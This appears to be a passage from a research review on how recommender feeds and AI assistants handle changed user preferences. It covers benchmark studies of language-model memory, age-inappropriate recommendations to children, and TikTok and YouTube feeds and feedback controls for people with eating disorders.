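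The algorithms' ranking scores were reasonably good for most of these children. But 42 to 45% of the films recommended to under-18s were rated for people aged 17 or over. For anime, the share was 32 to 48%, depending on the algorithm and the child's age. A typical 16-year-old received about 11 unsuitable titles in a list of 25.

The children's own viewing explains much of this, since about 38% of the films they had liked carried such ratings. A system therefore scores higher on a standard accuracy test when it recommends more films with those ratings.

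The algorithms also recommended kinds of titles that children had not watched. Among the anime viewers under 18, 174 had never watched a title rated for people aged 17 or over. One algorithm, which bases its recommendations on similar users, recommended at least one such title to every one of them. These titles made up 26% of their recommendations on average, compared with 35% for children who had already watched some.

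A system that predicts a child's tastes from data on slightly older users may also recommend things she isn't ready for. As she grows up, different things become suitable for her, even if her tastes stay the same.

Age ratings are a crude measure of what suits a particular child, and no child in the study saw these recommendations. Real services can filter titles by rating, but only if they have the user's age.

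## Tests of AI assistants: do they notice that a preference has changed?

People can tell an AI assistant that their preferences have changed, but they often just mention a new job, a diagnosis or a break-up while asking for something else, and the assistant has to work out what that means for their preferences. Several recent tests measure how well language models do this. Most use simulated users, because it is rarely clear from real conversations when someone's preferences changed. The models do slightly worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. They miss many changes that users only imply, and do better when the user states the change.

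### A restaurant owner prepares for a debate

HorizonBench, the test by Li and colleagues, most directly compares changed and unchanged preferences. Its November 2026 version has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about simulated users. For each user, language models wrote six months of conversations with an assistant, about as much text as a 400-page book. Software records the user's preferences throughout. Occasionally a life event changes two to five of these preferences, and one conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations may or may not reflect the changes.

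One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen, not lecture. She enjoys its imagery and asks for more stories. Over the autumn, she goes through a restaurant fire and the rebuilding, and wins a heritage award. By November, according to the software's records, she prefers step-by-step plans to stories. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for a quick boost of confidence.

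The model being tested must choose one of five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan for the debate. The outdated one is a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, which would have suited the user in September. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips and a moment to breathe together. All five fit the occasion, so the correct choice depends on what she prefers now.

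It is debatable whether a fire and an award should make someone prefer plans to stories, so Li and colleagues tested whether people would draw such conclusions. For each of 60 questions, they showed three annotators the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the event. At least two annotators picked the designated new preference from five options on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70%. An annotator guessing at random would be right 20% of the time, so the events usually do contain enough information to infer the new preference.

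The annotators had an easier task than the models because they didn't have to find the relevant conversation among six months of others. On roughly one question in eight, most annotators didn't choose the official answer, so a model marked wrong on such a question may have judged the user reasonably. With only 60 questions, the share on which most people would agree with the official answer could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%.

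### A small gap on a hard test

All 25 models in the main experiment were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, a gap of 2.7 percentage points before rounding. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap, at 6.9 points.

Ten of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, mostly because of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. 9.4% of the candidates survived. This filter removes questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favours questions where the most sensible-sounding reply is wrong. A model that ignored the history and picked that reply would do worse than one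 that guessed.

A looser filter, which kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 38.9% on comparable histories. The best model then reached 73.7%. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences only narrowed from 2.9 to 2.5 points. We therefore can't use the overall scores to estimate how often assistants misjudge people in ordinary use, and the gap is more informative.

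That gap is small. When a preference has changed, the average model gets fewer than three more answers wrong per hundred questions, but it gets more than seventy wrong even when nothing has changed, so in this test people with stable preferences are served poorly too. The gap does have the same direction for every model, and it is about the same size whichever of three language models wrote the histories. However, questions about changed and unchanged preferences may also differ in difficulty for other reasons, which matters when the gap is this small.

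The evidence that models keep acting on the outdated preference in particular is weaker. When they got a question about a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies. That is about 22 outdated replies per hundred questions about changed preferences, instead of 19. Nearly all of the excess comes from histories written by OpenAI's o3, where 38.2% of the wrong answers were the outdated reply. For the other two writers, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%.

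The 25% benchmark also assumes that the wrong replies look equally plausible. The outdated preference may look more natural than the others, because a language model invented it to fit the user and later chose the alternatives for contrast. Giving the models the same replies without the history would show how often they pick the outdated one anyway.

The results don't show that accuracy recovers as users reveal more about their new preferences. In about two thirds of the histories, the new preference came up more often than the old one. Among histories written by o3, average accuracy was 20.8% in these cases and 34.4% where the old preference came up more often. Histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but in those by Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was slightly higher where the new preference came up more often. The histories may differ in other ways, but nothing here suggests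 that assistants would recover quickly if given a few more hints.

### Stated and implied changes

Li and colleagues ran a follow-up with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. To test whether the models were missing the evidence in a very long text or failing to draw the right conclusion from it, they cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any expressing the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user named the event and stated the new preference.

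| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so the length of the history wasn't the main problem. The extra sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox, tested as a check, made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 4.6 points. The content of the original extra sentence may therefore explain only about half of Gemini 4 Argon's 11-point gain.

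Even when the new preference was stated explicitly, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong and Gemini 4 Argon nearly a third. This may be partly because some replies are unclear. When the two models read replies one at a time and named the preference each one expressed, their answers matched the official record only about 82% of the time.

When Li and colleagues rewrote some of the original histories so that users stated their preferences plainly, the average gap between changed and unchanged preferences was 1.8 points, compared with 3.6 when users only hinted at them.

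Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *AlpsBench*, using 2,500 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They asked models to extract personal information worth remembering. Every model found a larger share of what users had said directly than of what they had implied. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 54% of the direct information and 47% of the implied, while GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the direct and less than 1% of the implied.

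AlpsBench also tests updating by giving a model its existing notes and a new conversation, then asking it to decide what to keep, add or modify. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.779 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both writing correct notes and not leaving any out. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.844 on the same scale, so the best model was not far behind people. But the model is given the one relevant conversation and doesn't have to find it, and GPT-5.2 generated the material for the updates. The score also covers notes that should stay the same, so it doesn't measure how well models handle changed preferences alone.

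These results suggest that one plain sentence, such as "I've stopped drinking, so please don't suggest wine", could help Joan more than months of hints. But the follow-up was easier than real use, because the sentence appeared among a handful of relevant conversations. Joan's assistant would have to write the sentence down or find it again months later.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

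An assistant may recognise that something has changed and still give the wrong help. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For instance, a man who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The model then gets three requests: to say whether he still cycles to work, to write a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day (which assumes his routine hasn't changed), and to plan his commute for the week.

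The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the requests correctly. Its results depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Type of request | New remark about the same fact | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old situation | 30% | 14% |
| Request for advice | 71% | 55% |

When someone who used to live in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a Portland apartment, the new remark and the outdated note are both about where they live. A remark about a broken leg is about an injury, but it also makes an earlier note about commuting outdated.

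The low scores in the middle row matter for people trying to change, because old habits can shape what they ask for. A woman recovering from an eating disorder might ask for her usual diet plan on a bad day. An assistant that could correctly say she was in recovery might still write the plan.

STALE contains only implied changes, so it can't show whether assistants would do better if users stated the changes. It covers changes in circumstances as well as preferences. The man with the broken leg, for example, may like cycling as much as ever and want to start again in the spring.

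Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. Their test, MemPABench, has four simulated users modelled on characters from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Each user works with an AI agent for 99 sessions over four simulated months. Five of each user's preferences change, always after something the agent did had an unwelcome result. The users react to what the agent does but never name the setting they want.

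To score on a changed preference, the agent has to choose correctly both before and after the change, so an agent that always behaved the same way would score zero. Four language models scored 11.2% on average without any memory and 25.4% with the best memory system. Neither figure is impressive, since choosing at random would score about 20%.

When the researchers gave the models the user's current preference directly, so that they didn't have to find it in an old conversation, the score rose to 98.3%. Even then, only 60% of correct choices led to suitable behaviour for five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning. For example, a model might choose to hide its reasoning and then add a paragraph explaining why.

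### Why memory tools miss the change

Assistants usually work from retrieved passages or notes, so Li and colleagues also replaced the full history with ten messages. They chose the messages by shared words, by similar meaning or by how recent they were. All five models they tested did worse on changed preferences with every method. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, and the outdated reply made up a larger share of the models' errors.

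A search fails because the question tends to resemble the old preference more than the event that changed it. Mei's request for confidence before a debate resembles her earlier requests for comfort but has little in common with a conversation about a fire. Searching by shared words found the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random (22.1%). Suppose Joan had mentioned a worrying liver test but never said that she had stopped drinking. If she asked for a dinner menu, a search would find her taste for Burgundy but probably not the liver test.

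Notes written in advance don't solve the problem if they leave out the change. Using notes from Mem0, a tool that extracts them as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 was 19.9% accurate, about the same as with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote their own notes on the relevant conversations and were instructed to record any changed preference and the reason for it. They scored 21.5% and 42.0% using these notes, worse than when they reread the conversations.

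Search can also miss preferences that users have made fairly clear. The best memory system in MemPABench was a text file that the agent read in full. In a sample of cases, the text the agent read included a relevant preference 54% of the time with the file and 2% of the time with three systems that searched their memories. All of the systems had stored one user's objection to an unrequested reminder, but only the file gave it to the agent when a similar decision came up.

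A different design, the prototype CUPMem by Chao and colleagues, did much better in their scenarios. It checks old notes when new information arrives instead of waiting for a related question. If the user mentions a broken leg, it looks for notes that the injury might affect, including notes on other topics such as commuting. A language model then decides whether each note is still valid, out of date, replaced or uncertain. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% without a memory tool and 68.0% with CUPMem. Only one of the five existing memory tools tested with the same model beat its score without a tool. But the same team designed CUPMem and the test, and every scenario contains a change, so a tool that discarded valid notes too readily would not lose points.

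### Assuming a change that hasn't happened

An assistant can also assume that a preference has changed when it hasn't. It might stop joking with a man whose wife has died, although he would like the jokes to continue. It might start suggesting quiet holidays to a woman who has just said she was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, although her taste in holidays is the same.

Wrongly inferring that a preference has changed is a serious risk if most life events don't change most preferences. In HorizonBench, only 15% of life events change any preferences, a share the researchers based on their survey of real people. Suppose 100 recently bereaved people used to enjoy jokes in an assistant's replies and, matching that share, 15 of them no longer want any. Suppose also that the assistant detects 80% of the real changes but wrongly infers a change in 20% of the people who haven't changed. It would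 correctly stop joking with 12 people and wrongly stop with 17. Including the three changes it missed, it would make 20 mistakes, while an assistant that never adjusted would make 15.

The 15% figure may be too low for bereavement, since the survey concerned experiences that people had planned. An unwelcome joke could also hurt a grieving person more than a needlessly serious reply would. But the calculation shows why an assistant should be cautious about inferring new preferences from an event alone, and it could ask when it isn't sure.

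The tests do little to discourage assistants from inferring changes that haven't happened. HorizonBench includes unchanged preferences, but its results don't separate wrongly inferred changes from other errors. In one of STALE's examples, a user who had said they were used to life in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. Tuning an assistant to such examples might teach it to drop preferences too easily. A better test would use pairs of users who report the same bereavement, with later remarks showing that only one user's preferences have changed.

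Assistants can also mistake fiction for fact. If someone writes a story about a depressed teenager, for example, the assistant might record the character's depression as the user's own. In AlpsBench, GPT-4.1-mini correctly separated role-play from real personal information in 26% of cases, and none of seven memory tools improved on this. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% right without a memory tool.

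Real users also tended to reject answers that assumed more about them than their question had established. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information drawn largely from their ChatGPT history and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the answer without it 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. When the instructions encouraged more use of personal information, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

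The researchers picked pairs of answers in which memory made a substantial difference, so the results don't describe every use of memory. Among the comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while an AI judge chose it 67.2% of the time. A company that relied on the AI judge for testing could therefore personalize answers more than its users want.

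### When illness stays in the notes

An assistant may remember an illness or crisis correctly and bring it up where it doesn't belong. A woman who once discussed a panic attack might later ask for help with a job application and get advice about stressful workplaces. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a test called PersistBench, which checks whether an assistant wrongly applies memories from one area of life to another and whether its memories make it agree too readily with the user. Another test, OP-Bench, covers irrelevant and repetitive personalization.

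*MemEvoBench* (2026) lists several risks specific to mental health support. An assistant might store a tentative early impression and treat it as a diagnosis long after the symptoms have changed. It might also repeat earlier reassurance when someone is getting worse. In one scenario, a user has been waking up feeling heavy and unmotivated for six weeks, and the assistant suggests focusing on small daily wins. These scenarios illustrate possible failures but don't show how often they happen.

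AlpsBench offers some indirect evidence. Without a memory tool, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.79 out of 5 for how well its English replies suited the user emotionally. Every memory tool lowered the score, to between 1.79 and 2.68, but supplying the correct notes raised it to 3.21. This suggests that correct information about a person can make replies more suitable, and that wrong or irrelevant notes may make them less suitable than having no notes.

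Mental illness makes it especially hard to decide which notes about a person are right. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that recovery doesn't follow a straight line and argues that tests should check whether an assistant's replies remain appropriate as a person's needs change. A note written during a depressive episode might be accurate in January, wrong in April and accurate again in October, and an assistant that replaced it each time would have no record of the pattern.

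*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on preferences that change more than once. One simulated user enjoys strenuous hikes, avoids them after an injury and takes up light walks after recovering. On average, eight models correctly answered about 47% of four-option questions about such changes. Keeping a log of what had changed, when and why raised this only slightly, to 49%.

### Seeing and correcting what an assistant remembers

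Users could correct some of these mistakes if they could see and change the assistant's notes. People with mental health disorders who took part in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) asked for this kind of control. One liked that the assistant remembered things but said, "I'd want to choose what it keeps".

Current assistants offer some of that choice. ChatGPT users can delete or correct what it has saved, though removing a fact completely takes several steps. They can also ask for a summary of the information it has about them. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this by running a prompt in their own accounts, which produced a profile with details such as their age, job and preferences on ten topics. They could edit the profile for the study, but editing such a copy doesn't change what ChatGPT has stored. A summary may also leave out details that later affect a reply.

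Deleting a note isn't always the best correction. If Joan deletes the note about Burgundy, the assistant will stop treating her as a wine lover, but it may still suggest wine with dinner, as it might to anyone. A note that she has stopped drinking would prevent this, but it could also come up when she asks for help with a work party or a health insurance form. She would need to control both whether the assistant keeps the note and where it uses it.

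MemPABench suggests that current systems are bad at applying notes only in the right context. The text file helped agents follow changed preferences but made them worse at keeping work and personal preferences separate. When a user wanted different behaviour in the two settings, agents with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a personal conversation, and most of the agents applied the same rule at work, where the user wanted something else.

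## Deployed feeds: mental illness, and the controls for changing what is shown

People can tell an AI assistant in one sentence that they are recovering from an illness, but a video feed learns mostly from what they watch, which may include things they are trying to avoid. On TikTok, people with eating disorders receive far more videos about dieting and extreme thinness than other users do, possibly because the feed correctly predicts what will hold their attention. In tests with automated accounts, feedback buttons removed most of the videos on an unwanted topic, but the videos sometimes came back when an account started watching them again.

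### How researchers study real feeds

Outsiders can't see what TikTok shows a particular person, so some researchers ask users to share their data, a method known as data donation. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies of TikTok, eating disorders and body image, explains that European law gives people a right to the data a company holds about them. TikTok lets users download a file that lists the videos in their feed. Researchers can then look up each video's hashtags, sort the videos by topic and compare the results with users' answers to a questionnaire.

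Donated data has an important advantage over data from automated accounts because it comes from people who have the illness. But people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't, and hashtags are a rough guide to what a video contains. Some creators misspell them to avoid moderation, for instance by writing #proaana instead of #proana, which is short for "pro-anorexia".

### More dieting videos for people with eating disorders

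The main comparison comes from Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*. They analyzed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 people without. They looked for videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an article by a psychotherapist, quotes the main results:

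| Kind of video | Increase for people with eating disorders | Videos they receive for every 10 delivered to others |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 146% | 25 |
| Dieting | 335% | 44 |
| Exercise | 142% | 24 |
| Pro-eating-disorder | 4,343% | 444 |

An increase of 4,343% means about 44 times as many videos. Michigan State University (2026) mistakenly describes it as "over 4,000 times more".

These percentages don't show how many such videos people received. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, gives a rough idea. Its participants, also 42 people with eating disorders, received an average of 39 pro-eating-disorder videos in a month, or 1.2% of the average feed. If the ratio of 44 to 1 held here, people without an eating disorder would receive about one a month. Half of the participants received 13 or fewer, while in one person's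 feed a fifth of the videos were of this kind.

The smaller percentage increases could add more videos to a feed. If someone normally received 20 dieting videos a month, a 335% increase would add 67, compared with about 38 extra pro-eating-disorder videos in the estimate above.

Users' own likes explain little of the difference. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) review the 2024 results in *TikTok and Eating Disorders* and conclude that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. Heavier use doesn't explain the difference either, because the two groups used TikTok about equally, although people with eating disorders said they found it harder to stop.

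Griffiths and colleagues suspect that TikTok responds to passive signals, such as how long someone watches a video. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) supports this. Watching had the strongest effect on the feeds of its automated accounts, and the effect grew when they watched a video for longer or more than once. But *AutoLike* (2025) describes an analysis of donated data from 347 TikTok users in which liking and following led to the most personalized content. People also search, comment and follow accounts, so a small difference in likes doesn't prove that watch time is responsible.

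### What a comparison without random assignment can show

The 2024 comparison was observational, so it can show that the feeds differ but not why. People with eating disorders may watch dieting videos for longer, so their feeds show them more. The videos may also have made some people's illness worse. Or an earlier interest in fashion or sport may have affected both their feeds and their risk of illness.

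Experiments can test whether the videos do harm, because the researchers decide who watches what. In *#ForYou?*, Madison Blackburn and Rachel Hogg studied how pro-anorexia TikTok videos affect women's body image. Scimex (2024) reports in *Less than 10 mins of TikTok may be enough to make women feel worse about their bodies* that even neutral videos had a harmful effect, but diet videos had the worst. But feeling worse after ten minutes is much less serious than developing an illness.

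Few studies have followed TikTok users over time. Griffiths and colleagues' review describes a survey of 229 Belgian girls, repeated over about nine months, that found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image or the reverse. The survey had too few participants to reliably detect changes within individuals. Another study followed 252 women at university for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, as they would if the illness shaped the feed. But the analysis didn't separate changes within each person from lasting differences between people.

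A stronger experiment would remove dieting and pro-eating-disorder videos from the feeds of a random half of volunteers and track everyone's symptoms. Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity shows that a platform can run this kind of test. Removing harmful videos would raise fewer ethical problems than adding them.

The 2024 comparison also can't show whether feeds are slow to adjust when people recover. A dieting video in the feed of someone who is ill may reflect what currently attracts them, not an outdated preference. To test whether feeds still reflect outdated preferences, researchers would need data from the same people before and after recovery. NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use* advertises a University of Melbourne study that follows people for six months, which could help if some participants recover in that time.

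### Recovery videos that encourage the illness

People trying to recover may look for recovery videos, but these can contain the material they want to avoid. For *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths and colleagues collected 250 TikTok posts in June 2025, the top 25 under each of ten popular recovery hashtags. Half of the posts contained elements that encourage eating disorders, such as before-and-after pictures, calorie counts and descriptions of starvation as euphoric.

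Messages that supported recovery appeared in 58.4% of posts, so at least some posts must have contained both these and messages that encouraged an eating disorder. The researchers didn't log in, which limited the effect of personalization, and they chose posts that TikTok ranked highly. The 50% figure therefore applies to what someone might find by searching for a popular hashtag, and the share among all recovery posts could be higher or lower. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgment about what encourages an eating disorder.

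The second part of the study used data donated by 42 people. They received an average of 5,871 videos in a month, of which 139 had recovery hashtags and 39 had pro-eating-disorder hashtags. People who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.81 after controlling for the total number of videos each person received, and 0.77 when the researchers compared shares of the feed instead of numbers of videos.

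About a quarter of the eating-disorder videos had both kinds of hashtag. The researchers left these out of the main analysis, so the correlations don't come from counting the same video twice.

The correlations can't show that watching a recovery video causes TikTok to recommend a harmful one, because a person preoccupied with eating disorders may seek out both kinds. The study also didn't examine which kind appeared first in each feed. Griffiths and colleagues describe an earlier study of Pinterest, an image-sharing site, that comes closer to testing the sequence. After users viewed posts about recovery, Pinterest recommended material that reinforced eating disorders. To test for causation on TikTok, researchers could give several automated accounts the same history, have only some of them watch recovery videos, and count the pro-eating-disorder videos each account was then shown.

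Symptom severity had no detectable correlation with the number or share of either kind of video. All the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.08. With 42 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41 but only a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.1. The study gives some evidence against a strong relationship but can't rule out a weak one.

The 2024 study did find that the feeds of people with more severe symptoms leaned more towards the four kinds of video it examined. The results may differ because this study also counted appearance, dieting and exercise videos, which are far less extreme. If its analysis of symptoms included people without eating disorders, it would also have covered a wider range of severity, which makes a relationship easier to detect.

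People in recovery are sometimes advised to follow recovery accounts. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this won't work unless people also remove harmful material from their feeds, for instance by blocking accounts that promote eating disorders.

### When accurate prediction is the problem

A feed could serve someone with an eating disorder badly because it predicts her behaviour accurately. Suppose a woman who is trying to recover finishes 80% of the calorie-counting videos she sees and 50% of other videos. If 10 of the next 100 videos are about counting calories, she will finish about 53. If 40 are, she will finish about 62. A system optimised for finished videos will show her more of what she is trying to avoid, and a more accurate system will detect the pattern sooner.

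Some people with eating disorders are in conflict about seeing harmful content, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves. One person who answered a survey by Beat, a British eating disorder charity, wrote that with anorexia "there is a part of me that wants to see" harmful content. A young woman quoted by HealthTimes, an Australian news site, said "the eating disorder wants it". The attraction may last for years after someone decides to recover. Giving less weight to old data wouldn't help, because their recent viewing would show the same attraction.

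But the donated data are also consistent with a less accurate system. TikTok may fail to tell recovery videos from pro-eating-disorder videos because the two use similar words and pictures and have many of the same viewers. In that case, a woman who wanted only recovery videos would receive both, and more accurate predictions would help her.

Watching times could show which explanation is right. If people with eating disorders watch pro-eating-disorder videos for as long as recovery videos, the feed is probably predicting their attention correctly. If they skip the harmful ones within a second or two and the feed still shows them, it is predicting badly. The study of 347 TikTok users measured what percentage of each video people watched, so the same may be possible for people with eating disorders. A questionnaire would also have to ask whether they wanted to see fewer of these videos, because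 some people who are ill may not want to recover yet, and their viewing wouldn't conflict with what they want on reflection.

### Depression, self-harm, gambling and alcohol

The evidence on other conditions is much thinner. *The Paradox of Tik Tok Anti-Pro-Anorexia Videos* links one adolescent's feed to self-harm as well as anorexia. As Kruger and colleagues summarise the case, the girl's feed had filled with videos meant to combat anorexia, but she reported that they inspired her to restrict her eating. One case can't show how often this happens or whether she would have become ill anyway.

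For gambling and alcohol, most of the evidence concerns advertising. ADM+S (2024), an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, used donated data to examine the advertisements Facebook showed to ordinary users. It found harmful and possibly illegal gambling advertisements, and worrying patterns in alcohol advertising. Neither that study nor Hayden and colleagues' study of eleven Australians compared people with and without gambling or drinking problems.

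Researchers could repeat the 2024 comparison with people who have gambling problems, but depression would need a different design. Its symptoms can come and go, and a person's viewing may differ between good and bad months. Donated files from a longer period would let researchers compare the same person's feed before, during and after an episode. That would rule out lasting differences between people as an explanation, and show whether the feed returned to normal when the person recovered.

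### YouTube's feedback buttons

People can try to correct a feed that keeps showing them unwanted videos. In 2022, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published the first quantitative test of YouTube's feedback buttons. Its researchers gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every recommended video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, a different one for each randomly assigned group.

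Of the YouTube controls Mozilla tested, "Don't recommend channel" left later recommendations least similar to the rejected videos. In surveys and interviews, volunteers generally found YouTube's controls ineffective and said getting results took sustained effort.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found that a different button worked best. In August 2022, they had automated accounts watch 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as left-wing politics or criticism of religion. They then tried a single method of getting rid of the subject on each account. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos was the most effective, removing on average 88% of the subject's recommendations from the homepage. Deleting videos from the viewing history didn't work as well, although it seems the natural way to deal with an outdated preference.

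The buttons had little effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing. Watching the 40 videos had hardly affected those recommendations either, so there was little for the buttons to remove.

Mozilla's volunteers may have got weaker results because they could press the button on one video and then watch something similar, while the automated accounts did nothing that contradicted their feedback. Liu and colleagues describe this as a weakness of Mozilla's test because it makes each button's effect harder to isolate. But someone with conflicting desires may well behave as the volunteers did, so Mozilla's results could be the better guide for them.

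Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% had never heard of "Not interested", the most effective button in the automated test. Of those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is about 46% of the whole sample. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues quote TikTok's guidance that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". That may be good advice for people whose viewing reflects what they want, but a person who can't help watching dieting videos will probably get more of them.

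In one of Kaplan and colleagues' tests of skipping and the "Not Interested" button, six automated accounts with the same history of watching cooking videos each received another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped every video, and 4.75% for those that used the button. Compared with continued watching, the button cut cooking's share by 84%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of an account that had shown no interest in cooking.

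Correcting the feed took little effort in this test. Each account pressed the button about ten times, on 4.75% of 200 videos. The people with eating disorders who donated their data received about 196 videos a day on average, so 200 videos is about a day's viewing for them. If real feeds respond in the same way, someone who has simply lost interest in a topic could remove most of it from their feed within a day or so, provided they know where to find the button.

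In the main experiment, the accounts that used the button watched each video on the topic before marking it. This suggests that the button can work even after someone has given in and watched, which is encouraging for people who are conflicted about watching.

An 84% reduction might still not be enough for someone who finds a single video distressing. If the "Not Interested" button worked equally well on the 39 pro-eating-disorder videos that people received in a month, about six would remain. Kaplan and colleagues note that users often complain that the button doesn't work, and that a statistically clear effect can still fall short of what people expect.

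The results may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated earlier tests after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the automated accounts behaved also affected the results. TikTok's data on these accounts contained signs that the platform might have ignored some deliberate actions, such as likes. Tests with automated accounts could therefore underestimate how well the same actions work for people.

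### When someone starts watching again

Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happens if a user signals disinterest in a topic for 200 videos and then goes back to watching it. They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics. In each run, some accounts kept skipping or marking videos while others resumed watching them. The researchers counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the one that didn't.

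| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Across all three topics, the videos came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping but only 5 of 15 after using the button. So the button's effect usually lasted for the 200 videos after its use ended, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would last for weeks.

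The numbers for sports betting may be lower because betting is a rare topic on TikTok. After 200 videos of negative feedback, an account may have received so few betting videos that it had little chance to start watching them again.

A relapse in this experiment isn't necessarily a fault. A person who stops watching cooking videos for a while and then returns to them probably wants to see more. For someone with a gambling problem, the same behaviour may be a lapse they regret, but the feed receives the same signal. The automated accounts watched every video on the topic that appeared, so the results don't show whether one evening of watching would bring the videos back.

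They also don't show that TikTok keeps recommending videos based on old interests. An account that starts watching a topic should receive more of it than an account that keeps rejecting it, even if TikTok uses none of their earlier viewing history. A fairer test would compare an account returning to betting videos with a new account that starts watching them. If the returning account's feed filled with betting videos faster, the old interest would still be affecting its recommendations, and people who had given up gambling would be at a particular disadvantage.

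### Keyword filters and fresh feeds

TikTok also lets users block keywords and refresh their feeds, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test either control. Griffiths and colleagues suggest in their review that refreshing the feed, blocking creators and using "Not Interested" may help people with eating disorders. They warn that nobody has yet validated these strategies and that the old pattern may return. Instagram has introduced similar controls, but the YouTube and TikTok experiments can't show how well Instagram's controls work.

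The recovery videos suggest why a keyword filter might work poorly. If a woman blocks #proana, she will still receive posts that use only recovery hashtags, and half of the popular ones in the 2026 study contained harmful elements. If she also blocks the recovery hashtags, she will lose the posts that support her. Misspellings make filtering even harder. Griffiths and colleagues needed software that recognised near matches, followed by a manual check, to find pro-eating-disorder videos.

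A fresh feed should help someone whose interests have changed, since it removes the influence of the old ones. It would help less if the person still stops to watch videos they are trying to avoid. The automated account that searched for sports betting shows how quickly a new feed can fill with one topic. A person who didn't search would probably give TikTok a weaker signal, but if they lingered on every dieting video, the new feed could soon look much like the old one. Researchers could measure how quickly this happens by resetting accounts with the same history, then having each account watch none, a tenth or half of the unwanted videos.

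## Interviews: grief, separation, recovery and changes of identity or belief

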